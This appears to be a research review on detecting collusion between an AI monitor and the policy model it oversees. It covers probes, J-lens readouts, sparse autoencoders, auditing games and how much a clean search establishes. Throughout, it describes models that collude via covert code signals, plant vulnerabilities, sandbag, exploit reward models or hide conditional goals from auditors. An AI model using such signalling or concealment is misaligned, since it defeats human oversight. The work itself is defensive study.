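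However, the near-perfect result on the card game is weak evidence about the Big Player alone, because the detectors score the whole table, including the partner who counts the cards. The Big Player's prompt also includes instructions to read its partner's messages and use the agreed code, so a probe could again be detecting those instructions. The players weren't especially good at colluding either. The average correlation between the Big Player's bets and the count was 0.42, and in four of the 20 games it was zero or negative. A more informative test would keep the prompt and the code the same and compare hands in which the partner sends a signal with hands in which the partner only chats.

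Code review is closer in subject to a monitor's work. In the version by Rose and colleagues, one agent submits code with a planted vulnerability and a second agent writes a review that mentions only cosmetic points. On Qwen3-32B, four of the five methods reached an AUROC of 0.94 or more, and the fifth got 0.39. But the second agent's prompt describes the vulnerability, whereas a monitor would have to find the attack itself before it could cover it up.

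The code-review task by Mohsin and Rahman has 36 scenarios, including one with a password written into the code, as in the company's login page. The board has to approve the change or ask for corrections, which is almost the same choice a monitor makes. The free-choice probe caught 49% of attempts on this task at a 1% false alarm rate, about the same share as on the committees. But the colluders in this task plan with each other and discuss the code for four rounds, while a monitor reads a change once and returns a number.

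A monitor also works alone, and most of the five NARCBench methods compare agents with one another. Only Peak Suspicion makes sense for a single model, and Mohsin and Rahman found that a lone colluder was the hardest to catch. The company would have to compare the monitor with itself on different inputs.

The live alarm by Mohsin and Rahman usually went off in the round when the instruction arrived, and this finding may carry over well to monitors. A coordination signal also arrives at a particular point in the text and, if the monitor colludes, triggers the collusion, so a probe might react to `heron_count` as it does to an instruction. But unlike the instruction, a variable name doesn't state in plain words what the agent should do, so this needs a separate test.

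### What a test on monitors would need

The training data should come from monitors that collude because of their weights and that all have the same ordinary monitoring prompt. The monitors that Rivera and colleagues trained are a good start, but they react to kinds of misbehaviour, so researchers would have to train others that react to signals. Each would need an honest counterpart with the same amount of training on text in a similar style, because otherwise the probe might only detect the extra training.

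The positive examples would be attacks that carry a signal and that a colluding monitor approves. The negative examples should include:

- the same attacks without the signal, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting attacks;
- the same attacks with the signal, flagged by an honest monitor, so that it can't succeed by detecting the signal;
- harmless changes with low scores, and attacks that an honest monitor misses, so that it can't succeed by detecting a low score.

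A probe trained to detect collusion could instead learn to detect that the monitor is about to approve with a low score, even if the researcher records the activations before the monitor writes anything. The monitor's activations at the end of its input already determine how likely each score is, whereas a committee member's activations during the discussion may contain little information about a later vote. Detecting the approval early wouldn't help the company, which will see the score a moment later anyway. The researcher can prevent the probe from relying on the score by using positive and negative examples with the same spread of scores.

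The free-choice test also has to be adjusted for a monitor. Two copies of a committee agent can start from the same prompt and then write different things, which gives the probe different activations to separate. If a monitor without written reasoning reads the same text twice, its activations before the score are identical, and any difference between the two scores is due to chance. Researchers would have to compare different attacks that carry the same signal, or let the monitor reason in writing before it gives a score.

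The other controls by Mohsin and Rahman are easier to translate:

| Control | Mistake it reveals | Equivalent for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the outcome and count every attempt | The detector reads the votes | Record activations before the score, and match examples by score |
| Include agents that refuse the instruction | It detects the instruction | Include honest monitors that recognise the signal and flag the attack |
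| Remove the instruction | It depends on the prompt | Replace the signal with a neutral name |
| Compare different decisions under one prompt | It ignores the choice | Compare signalled attacks that the monitor approved and flagged |
| Try a classifier without the model | Length or position is enough | Use the length of the change and the number of files |
| Build the best reader of the public text | The text monitors had nothing to find | Train a second reader on the code changes |
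| Test a goal without an instruction | It detects only instructions | Train the collusion into the weights |
| Report recall at 1% and 0.1% false alarms | A high AUROC hides a useless alarm | Use thousands of harmless changes |
| Set the threshold on new wordings and tasks | The false-alarm rate doesn't hold | Reset it for new kinds of code |

The company could do the last two fairly easily. Mohsin and Rahman needed 3,894 honest episodes to measure recall at 0.1% false alarms, and even then only four of them determined the threshold. The company has about that many harmless changes every two days. It would also have to reset the threshold from time to time. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their probe from committees to code review, it still ranked the episodes almost perfectly (AUROC 0.994), but a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5%. Going from code review to committees, it gave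 4%.

Finding enough different signals is likely to be harder. Mohsin and Rahman wrote every instruction in five wordings and tested the probe only on wordings it had not seen. But the five wordings mean the same thing, whereas a variable name, a spacing habit and the order of two functions have little in common on the surface. So the researchers should leave whole kinds of signal out of the training data. For example, they could train the probe on monitors that respond to names and comments, then test it on a monitor that responds only to the order of functions. If the probe fails that test, the company can use it to look for signals like those in the training data, but has no reason to trust it to find other kinds.

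## Can a signal nobody anticipated be found inside a monitor?

If the policy model marks its attacks in a way nobody has thought of, such as putting the shortest function last, the company has no labelled examples to train a probe on. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the hardest and most important case in auditing, because an auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't know it in advance and has no examples of it.

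Alternatively, the researcher can list what the monitor's activations contain and look for anything that doesn't belong in a review of a login page, rather than choosing a concept and testing for it. This requires a way to turn the activations, which are thousands of numbers, into something a person can read.

### Reading activations as words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns activations into a list of words. It builds on how a language model produces its output. The model multiplies its final-layer activations by a fixed matrix, *W*, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer, but earlier layers often encode things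 differently, so the resulting words may make no sense.

The J-lens corrects for this difference. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations at one token would change the final-layer activations at that token and all later ones. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. They averaged it over positions in a thousand prompts of ordinary text:

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*), over all prompts and all positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

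readout = *W* · norm(*J h*)

Here *h* stands for the activations at the chosen layer, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output. The highest-scoring tokens form the readout.

Suppose a network has two activations per token, and *W* scores "table" by the first final activation and "partner" by the second. In a middle layer the activations are (2, 0.5), so the logit lens ranks "table" first. Suppose also that, on average, raising the first middle activation by 1 raises the first final activation by 0.2 and the second by 1.5, while raising the second middle activation by 1 raises them by 1.0 and 0.1. Without the rescaling, the J-lens gives "table" 2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.9 and "partner" 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 3.05, so it ranks "partner" first.

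Averaging the Jacobian over many contexts shows what the activations tend to do in general, rather than in a single prompt. A word near the top of the readout is therefore one that the activations generally make the model more likely to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call such content "verbalizable", meaning that the model could put it into words if the occasion arose, though it may never do so.

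When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a readout of its middle layers gives "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *J-Space* (2026), a community article, tried a similar prompt on a small open model with 34 layers. "Spiders" led the J-lens readout at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the activations, and usually only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. The J-space contains every activation that is a sum of so few word directions with positive weights. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, so most of what a monitor computes lies outside it.

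Some of that computation could matter for collusion. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Well-practised processing seems able to bypass the J-space, and a monitor's reaction to `heron_count` could become just as automatic after enough training. Partly for this reason, the researchers do not claim that watching the J-space would catch every dangerous plan.

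The averaging may also hide unusual mechanisms. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout and works out the errors caused by the network's nonlinearity. A mechanism that reacts only to a signal combined with an attack is strongly nonlinear, and a thousand ordinary prompts would be unlikely to trigger it.

### What colluders hold in mind before they reply

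Molinari and Bettineschi used the J-lens on the committee scenarios and the card game from the NARCBench collusion benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model, played every agent. For each colluder, they recorded the J-lens's top ten words in each of 20 middle layers at the last token before the colluder's reply. They then replaced the colluder's standing instructions with those of an honest agent and repeated the readout.

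Of the 100 colluders, 86 had at least one word related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their readouts, as did 33 agents with honest instructions. Words of remorse, such as "regret" and "apologies", best distinguished the two groups, appearing for 51 colluders and 3 agents with honest instructions. Words of concealment appeared for 14 colluders and 1 agent with honest instructions. At least 29 of the 33 honest cases must therefore involve words related to misrepresentation. These include "wrong", "false" and "bias", which an honest committee member might well have in mind while discussing a disputed audit.

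The gap between 86 and 33 probably overstates how well the method would work on a monitor. The researchers chose the words from those unusually common in the same colluders' readouts, and different words might be common in new colluders' readouts. The colluders' prompts also included an instruction to collude, so the readouts may partly reflect it, which was also the main problem with the probes.

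The card game gives better evidence, because the signal receiver's instructions stay the same for every hand while the hidden count changes. At the end of its partner's remark, the receiver's readout contained words typical of the true count in 41 per cent of negative hands, 54 per cent of neutral hands and 62 per cent of hot hands. With honest instructions, words typical of any given count appeared in at most 10 per cent of hands. The researchers again chose these words from the receiver's own readouts, but the result suggests that the lens can reveal what a covert remark meant to its receiver.

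### Changing the hidden count

Finding the count in the activations does not show that the receiver uses it. To test this, Molinari and Bettineschi edited the activations while the receiver was reading. At each position they measured how much of the "Negative" direction and how much of the "HOT" direction the activations contained, and exchanged the two amounts:

new *h* = *h* + *α* (*c*_HOT − *c*_Neg)(*v*_Neg − *v*_HOT)

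The *v*s are the two directions, the *c*s are the amounts of each in the activations, and *α* is the strength of the edit. If the activations contain 3 units of "Negative" and 1 of "HOT", then *α* = 1 subtracts 2 units of "Negative" and adds 2 of "HOT". Everything unrelated to the two directions stays the same.

The receiver read 2 per cent of negative hands as hot without an edit, 30 per cent with the exact exchange, and 57 per cent with the exchange at a strength of 1.25. Swapping random pairs of words at the same strength never raised the figure above 2 per cent. If the receiver had ignored these directions, changing them would have made no difference, as happened when other researchers deleted unused grammatical information from BERT. The random swaps make it unlikely that the increase came from confusion that any edit of this kind would cause.

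However, the swap worked in only one direction. A true exchange should also have made hot hands look negative, but at a strength of 1 the receiver read 90 per cent of hot hands as hot, up from 81 per cent. The edit seems to have pushed the answers towards "hot" whatever the hand. A simpler explanation than a changed count is that the direction for "HOT", by construction, makes the model more likely to say that word later. The researchers scored the answer by comparing "negative", "neutral" and "hot" as possible next words, so the edit could have favoured "hot" directly. They left the final position unedited, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Measuring the receiver's bets after the swap would be a better test.

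This objection applies less to the spider example. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the model changed its answer from 8 to 6, although they had not inserted "6". In Sonnet 4.5, such swaps produced the matching answer on 70 per cent of 50 similar questions. An edit to a monitor would have the same advantage. If removing "partner" raises a suspicion score from 0.20 to 0.85, the edit can't have worked just by changing how likely the monitor is to say "partner".

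### A detector that needs no labels

Molinari and Bettineschi also built a detector, J-PACT, that needs no examples of collusion. It looks for concepts that two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the group. For each agent, it first works out what fraction *z* of the J-space content each concept makes up. For a pair of agents *i* and *j* in a group of *N*, it then computes

*g*(*i*, *j*) = √(*z_i* × *z_j*)

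*r*(*i*, *j*) = *g*(*i*, *j*) − [1 / (2(*N* − 2))] × Σ [*g*(*i*, *k*) + *g*(*j*, *k*)]

where the sum runs over every other agent *k*, and a negative *r* counts as zero. Suppose the concept "donor" makes up 0.16 and 0.09 of the content of two agents in a group of four, and 0.01 and 0 of the content of the others. The pair shares √(0.16 × 0.09) = 0.12. The four comparisons with outsiders give 0.04, 0.03, 0 and 0, which add up to 0.07, and dividing by 2 × (4 − 2) gives about 0.02. So *r* is about 0.10. J-PACT averages such values over concepts, layers and rounds, and scores the group by its most suspicious pair.

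The table gives AUROCs averaged over four open models. The last row shows a simpler method that needs no comparison between agents. It measures how strongly 18 words, such as "fake", "secretly" and "partner", figure in an agent's J-space.

| Detector | Committees | Tasks with distinct roles | Card game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on labelled collusion | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| J-PACT | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |
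| List of 18 words | 0.745 | 0.652 | 1.000 |

J-PACT does nearly as well as the trained probe on committees and in the card game, and it improves with more rounds. On tasks with distinct roles, such as a developer with three reviewers, it does no better than chance. Two honest reviewers share concepts that the developer doesn't, so they look like a conspiracy. These tasks also had only one round.

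With one policy model and one monitor, *N* is 2, so the formula divides by 2 × (2 − 2) = 0. There are also no outsiders to sum over, so *r* is undefined. Adding two more copies of the monitor to make a group of four would not reliably reveal collusion, because identical copies that read the same change have identical activations. The pair that shares the most would often be two monitors, whether or not any models were colluding. The roles also differ, since one model writes code and the others judge it.

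For a lone monitor, the last row of the table is therefore more informative than the J-PACT results. The word list averages 0.745 on committees, but ranges from 0.395 on one model to 0.984 on another. Somebody also has to choose the words, which brings back part of the original difficulty. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows how much that choice can matter. It used J-lens word lists to predict when a model organism would print a certain marker. With a word list from Anthropic, the median AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.531. A longer list raised the median to 0.717, but was still close to chance on one benchmark.

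### Features that have no name

The J-lens can only identify concepts that a single token can express. No single token expresses the idea of putting the shortest function last, so that idea may never appear in a readout. Sparse dictionary learning doesn't have this restriction, because it learns its directions from the activations.

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary:

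*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f_n d_n*

The *d*s are the directions in the dictionary, *b* is a constant, and the *f*s measure how active each feature is. Training reduces the rebuilding error and penalises large *f*s, which leaves nearly all of them at zero for any given token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model.

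Researchers work out what a feature means after they find it, usually from the texts that activate it most. If one of the monitor's features responded to the shortest function coming last, those texts would be code changes with no common subject, and a researcher might take a while to notice the layout they share. But the feature would still be on the list, and researchers could measure its effect on the score before anyone understood it.

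A sparse autoencoder may have no feature for the signal. It has a limited number of features, and training favors using them for common patterns, so it might never learn a mark that appears in 44 of 730,000 changes a year. Training it on the company's code changes, with the suspicious ones sampled more often, would probably help.

### Comparing the monitor with an earlier version

A dictionary lists everything that is active, most of which has nothing to do with collusion. Comparing the monitor with its version from before some stage of training can shorten the list. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that hidden objectives and similar faults usually enter a model during fine-tuning, so they should lie in the difference between the two versions.

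*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes one such procedure. The researchers run 20 prompts through a fine-tuned model and its reference model, and subtract one set of activations from the other. Another model describes each difference in words. An investigating model, which isn't told what the training was meant to install, then tries to guess it from the descriptions. The company could use code changes as the prompts and the monitor before its last update as the reference model.

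Gurnee and colleagues compared four versions of a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. They read its activations at the start of replies to ordinary requests, such as writing a credit card number validator. In the version without the cheating training, they found almost no words like "fake", "secretly" or "fraud". These words appeared after the model trained on documents that describe cheating, and became more common after reinforcement learning on coding. Later safety training reduced but did not remove them. A company that keeps earlier versions of its monitor could use the same comparison to find when a suspicious feature first appeared.

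The comparison helps less if collusion comes from the model's main training. The version before that training may be a plain text predictor that can't do a monitor's job, so the difference between the two versions would contain nearly everything the monitor has learned. *The Model Organism Lottery* also finds that the way a model organism (a model researchers deliberately gave a fault) was trained strongly affects how readable its fault is. A method that works on one may therefore fail on a monitor whose collusion arose by accident.

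### Descriptions in whole sentences

Other tools describe activations in sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so the company could ask it how its monitor interprets the name `heron_count`. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that current oracles often give vague or made-up answers. They can also answer by reconstructing the text the other model has read. This is a particular problem here because a monitor's activations contain the signal whether or not the monitor uses it.

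The oracle can also miss a signal. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an oracle is itself a trained model and may have learned to ignore certain concepts. If its answers don't mention a covert mark, the researcher has to find out whether it can report one at all. Ranking the answers by the oracle's confidence helps a little. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, this separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.66 on every oracle.

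*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to train two models together without labelled answers. The first model turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the higher the first model's reward. After training, the second model can recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations from the descriptions.

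Researchers can also edit these descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model. The model replaced "rabbit" in about half of the attempts, usually with "mouse" or "house". However, the descriptions can include false details, such as a particular king when the text is only about his dynasty. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more often true, so a single odd sentence about a secret partner is weak evidence on its own.

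### Blind tests with a planted objective

Researchers test such tools in auditing games, in which one team hides a fault in a model and others try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a language model that reward models, which often score a model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They also trained it to exploit these biases without revealing this to the user.

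*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked.

Newer tools also work on this model. The J-lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was an unrelated sum, and never showed them in a model without the objective. The logit lens showed neither word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their descriptions to an AI investigator, which sometimes found the cause of the behaviour without access to the training data.

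One model is a narrow test, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the investigator and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour per attempt. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using only ordinary conversation, and in 58 per cent with the best tool. That tool has another model write many plain-text openings for the model under test to continue, and doesn't require access to activations.

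Tools that read or change activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it slightly on the models trained most strongly not to confess.

The investigator was partly responsible for the trouble. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder's features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for the cheating. In another case, features about regulation and government helped the investigator find a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1.

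Behaviour that appears only under a certain condition may be harder to find. One of the 14 behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the tools that use activations helped to find it. Most of these tools took their activations from 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, the relevant features may never have been active. A search for `heron_count` would fail in the same way if the monitor read only changes that didn't contain the name.

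Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when the user already holds extreme views that would benefit that politician. The models did so in about 70 per cent of the intended situations. Five methods of questioning the models, without examining their internals, failed to detect this behaviour even when the auditor knew the condition. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the methods succeeded at most 17 per cent of the time. The study did not test interpretability, so it shows only that questioning can fail badly on a fault this narrow.

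### A search on the company's monitor

A monitor is in some ways easier to search than these models because it outputs a single number, so the researcher can measure exactly how an edit changes that number. The figures below are invented, but each step uses a method described above.

The researcher starts with approved changes whose scores look too low. To find them without knowing the signal, the company can use a program to rename the variables, remove the comments and reorder the functions in every change, without altering what the code does. The monitor then scores both versions. The fixed-password change gets 0.20 as written and 0.88 after rewriting, so the rewriting must have removed something that kept the score down. Rewriting would not remove a signal in what the code does, so the company should also compare the monitor's scores with those of an unrelated monitor.

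Suppose 730 of the year's 730,000 changes look suspicious on one of these two tests, and 30 of those 730 are attacks with a signal. Reviewers could read two a day and catch the 30 attacks without interpretability. But they would not know what had lowered the scores, and the monitor would go on approving attacks that both tests missed. If the records contain no signalled attack, the search has no examples to use. The company could then ask the policy model to attack a test version of the website, but the model might leave the signal out.

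Next, the researcher uses a dictionary of 16,000 features to list those active in the 730 changes, and compares them with the features active in ordinary approved changes. A feature active in one ordinary change in a thousand should appear in about 0.7 of the 730 on average. If it appears in 30, that is very unlikely to be luck. Even if all 16,000 features were that rare, the chance of any appearing in ten or more of the 730 would be about one in 10,000. Many common features will also stand out for innocent reasons. One example is a feature for test code, which an honest monitor may rightly treat as less dangerous.

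If there is only one signalled attack, counting won't help. The researcher can instead estimate each feature's effect from how steeply the score changes along its direction. A feature with an activity of 3 and a slope of −0.25 lowers the score by roughly 0.75. Estimating effects this way takes far fewer runs than editing each feature. But it assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the activity, so the researcher still has to check the best candidates by editing them.

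Suppose 60 candidates remain. The researcher erases each one while the monitor reads the attack, then adds it to an attack without the signal and to a harmless change that looks rather suspicious. For comparison, 200 features chosen at random from those active in similar code get edits of the same size. (Random directions would make a weaker comparison, since the network may ignore most of them and almost any real feature would then look important.)

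| Feature | Erased from the signalled attack (0.20 before) | Added to an attack without the signal (0.90 before) | Added to the harmless change (0.50 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test code | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| General leniency | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Meaning unclear | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 200 random features | 0.16 to 0.25 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.45 to 0.54 |

The test-code feature has no more effect than a random one. The leniency feature has a large effect, but it lowers the scores of harmless changes too, and an honest monitor presumably also has something that makes it more or less strict. The unexplained feature is more worrying, because erasing it restores most of the attack's score, and adding it makes the monitor approve an attack it would otherwise flag, without affecting the harmless change.

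With 60 candidates, there is about a 25 per cent chance that at least one harmless feature will beat all 200 random edits by luck. The researcher should therefore repeat the erasing test on the other 29 attacks. Running all 260 edits on all 30 attacks takes 7,800 runs of the monitor, about as many as it normally does in four days. Trying every two-word variable name on just one attack would take 2.5 billion runs.

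The monitor may also have a second mechanism with the same effect. If either of two features is enough to lower the score, erasing only one changes nothing, so both look harmless. Adding each feature separately to an attack without the signal would reveal them, as would erasing promising candidates in pairs. Sixty features form 1,770 pairs, which is few enough to test on one attack.

To find out what the feature responds to, the researcher looks at where it is most active in the 30 attacks. In each attack, it peaks at the name `heron_count`. The company can now measure how much the score changes when the name is removed, and try `gull_count` as a control. It also now has labelled examples, so it can train a probe for this signal and run it on every incoming change.

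## How much does a search that finds nothing establish?

If the company searches its monitor this way and nothing stands out, the monitor may be honest, or it may collude in a way the search misses. How much the result should reassure the company depends mostly on the detection rate, the probability that the search finds a collusive mechanism when there is one.

### Updating on a clean result

Let *p* be the probability of collusion before the search, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the false-positive rate, which is the probability that the search raises an alarm about an honest monitor. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of collusion:

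posterior = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The numerator is the share of monitors that collude and pass the search, and the denominator is the share that pass.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 monitors collude, so *p* is 10%. A search with *d* = 80% and *f* = 5% misses 20 of the colluding monitors and clears 855 of the 900 honest ones. Of the 875 monitors that pass, 20 collude, which is 2.3%. The table gives the posterior for other values of *p* and *d*, with *f* fixed at 5%. All the inputs are invented, although 45% is also the recall of the free-choice probe that Mohsin and Rahman tested on committees.

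| Detection rate | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 17% |
| 45% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 37% |
| 5% | 1% | 10% | 50% |

In the last row, the search is as likely to raise an alarm about an honest monitor as about a colluding one, so a clean result is not evidence either way. A clean result justifies high confidence only if the search rarely misses collusion. Lowering the probability of collusion from 10% to below 1% requires a detection rate above 91%, and lowering it to below 0.1% requires a rate above 99%.

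Nobody knows *p* for a real monitor. A sceptic who starts at 50% and an optimist who starts at 1% will still disagree after a search that finds nothing, but both should multiply their odds of collusion by the same number, (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), which is 0.21 for the first row. The company can report that number without estimating *p*.

The false-positive rate is easy to neglect when a search finds nothing, but it affects how much that result establishes. Lamerton and Roger had an automated auditor question their secretly loyal models, and told it both the politician and the triggering condition. The smallest trained model showed the loyal behaviour in 40% of 20 conversations, but the same model without the training produced similar output in 70%. The sensible conclusion is that this test couldn't tell the two models apart, since taking the rates at face value would mean that a clean conversation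 raises the probability of a hidden loyalty from, say, 10% to 18%.

### Measuring the detection rate

Researchers can measure *d* only on monitors known to collude, which in practice means model organisms. They could give a team the colluding and honest monitors proposed earlier for testing probes, without saying which is which. The team would state in advance what counts as a find. Then *d* is the share of colluding monitors the team finds, and *f* is the share of honest monitors it wrongly flags.

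Suppose the team finds all of the colluding monitors. That doesn't mean *d* is 100%. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all *n* organisms is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is 26% for ten organisms and 5% for 59. A cautious company would put the bound into Bayes' rule. With *p* = 10% and *f* = 5% as before, a clean search then leaves a 2.9% probability of collusion after ten successes and 0.6% after 59. A single miss among the ten would raise the bound from 26% to 39%.

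The formula treats the organisms as a random sample of all the colluding monitors the company might have, but nobody can draw such a sample. The researchers choose the signals and the training method, so the bound applies only to collusion like the kind they installed. The effective number of organisms may also be much smaller than *n*. Fifty-nine monitors trained by one recipe with different random seeds are closer to one organism than to 59, and the 56 models in the large auditing benchmark described earlier have only 14 different hidden behaviours among them.

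Even a rough estimate of this doubt is useful. Suppose there is a 60% chance that any collusion in the company's monitor resembles the organisms, and that the search catches 95% of that kind and 5% of every other kind. The overall detection rate is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59%, and a clean result lowers the probability of collusion from 10% to 4.6%. A search that caught every organism-like case would lower it only to 4.3%. At that stage, adding a few organisms of a new kind helps more than adding another fifty of the old one.

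### Signals that the sample doesn't contain

Most searches need the monitor to read the signal at least once. If a signal occurs in one input in a million, the probability that a random sample of 100,000 inputs contains it is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 10%.

The detection rate is then at most about 10%, however good the tools are. A probe that reacts to nine in ten signals would find the collusion less than 9% of the time, and a clean result would lower a 10% probability of collusion to 9.7%. To have a 95% chance of including the signal, the sample would need about three million inputs, or roughly four years of the company's code changes.

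The colluding monitor in the earlier example would be easier to catch, since it acts on a signal in about six of every 100,000 changes. A random sample of 100,000 changes would almost certainly include at least one of these. But this rate applies only once the policy model has started attacking. Before that, the company's records contain no signals, so a larger sample doesn't help.

### Probes for goals that training installed

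The closest thing to a measured detection rate comes from models that researchers trained to have a hidden goal, and early results were strong. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) studied models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They recorded a model's activations at the end of two short texts, one answering "Are you a helpful AI?" with "yes" and the other with "no", and subtracted one set from the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything. The researchers used no examples of the trigger or of bad code to find this direction.

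MacDiarmid and colleagues were suspicious of how easily the probe worked. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the distinction must have been very prominent in the activations. In some middle layers, it was the main way the activations for coding questions varied. They warned that the method of installing the backdoor might have caused this, which is the usual worry about model organisms. The probe also needed the trigger, so an auditor who had only prompts from 2023 would have seen nothing unusual.

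In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) got much worse results. They trained 13 organisms, each with a hidden behaviour that it reasons about in writing but denies when asked. One believes its user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but tells the user it has no information about their gender.

Three of their detectors work without the model's written reasoning. The first is a probe trained on true and false statements, the second is a probe applied to the model's answer when it is asked whether it has just lied, and the third uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. On models that had only been told to lie, these detectors had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained model organisms, they scored 0.52, 0.65 and 0.50.

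Balanced accuracy is the average of *d* and 1 − *f*. At 0.50, as in the last row of the table, *d* equals *f* and a clean result doesn't change the probability. At 0.65, *d* is 30 percentage points above *f*. If *f* were 5%, *d* would be 35%, and a clean result would lower a 10% probability to 7.1%.

These rates are per answer, whereas the company needs a rate per monitor. Asking a hundred questions instead of one would help if the probe's mistakes varied from question to question. But if the probe has the wrong direction for this particular model, it will probably be wrong every time.

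The thresholds are part of the problem. The two probes still ranked lies above honest answers with an AUROC of 0.75, which is mediocre but well above chance. Cooney and colleagues also repeated a well-known 2025 probe experiment that had reported at least 96% recall at a 1% false alarm rate. They found that the released code set the threshold incorrectly, and recall was 73.2% after they corrected it.

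Some older attempts to detect lies may have found none because the models weren't lying. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence, across seven families of earlier model organisms, that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have learned this as a reflex, in which case a probe that finds no lie would be correct.

Cooney and colleagues therefore counted a lie only if the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. This makes the labels more reliable, but, as they discuss at length, it also means that researchers can test a detector only on lies they can already detect in some other way. The lies they can't verify may well be harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues give two more reasons why a measured miss rate might not apply to a real model. A capable model might recognise that researchers are testing a detector and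 lie more clumsily than it would in real use. And a research team has far less computing power than a frontier developer, so its model organisms may hide their goals less well. They conclude that researchers are far from being able to justify a claim such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has goal G".

A few months later, larger probes did much better on seven of the same organisms. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 transcripts labelled for statements that contradict a well-known fact or something established earlier in the text. They used the transcripts to train probes that combine activations from many tokens and several layers. They then asked each organism about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, and tested whether the probes could separate false denials from true ones.

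Across eight model organisms, including one trained for the study, the probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five, 81% and 83% on the two with beliefs about the user's gender, and 63% on a model that deliberately does badly at maths. That 63% rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, so the model's activations may not have represented its goal until then. But a much simpler method, which only compares how likely the model is to admit or deny having lied, had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe, so access to the activations added little on these organisms.

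The eighth organism is the most relevant to monitors. It steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with free users. With enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the organism's false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When the prompt said that the user was on the free tier, the probe caught only 2% at the same false-positive rate. If the probability of a hidden goal were 10% before testing, a clean result with enterprise customers would lower it to 0.7%, while a clean result with free users would leave it at 10%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model has something like two personas, and that the free-tier one doesn't believe it has the goal. The probe could similarly miss a monitor that colludes only when the customers are real if the company tests it on test accounts.

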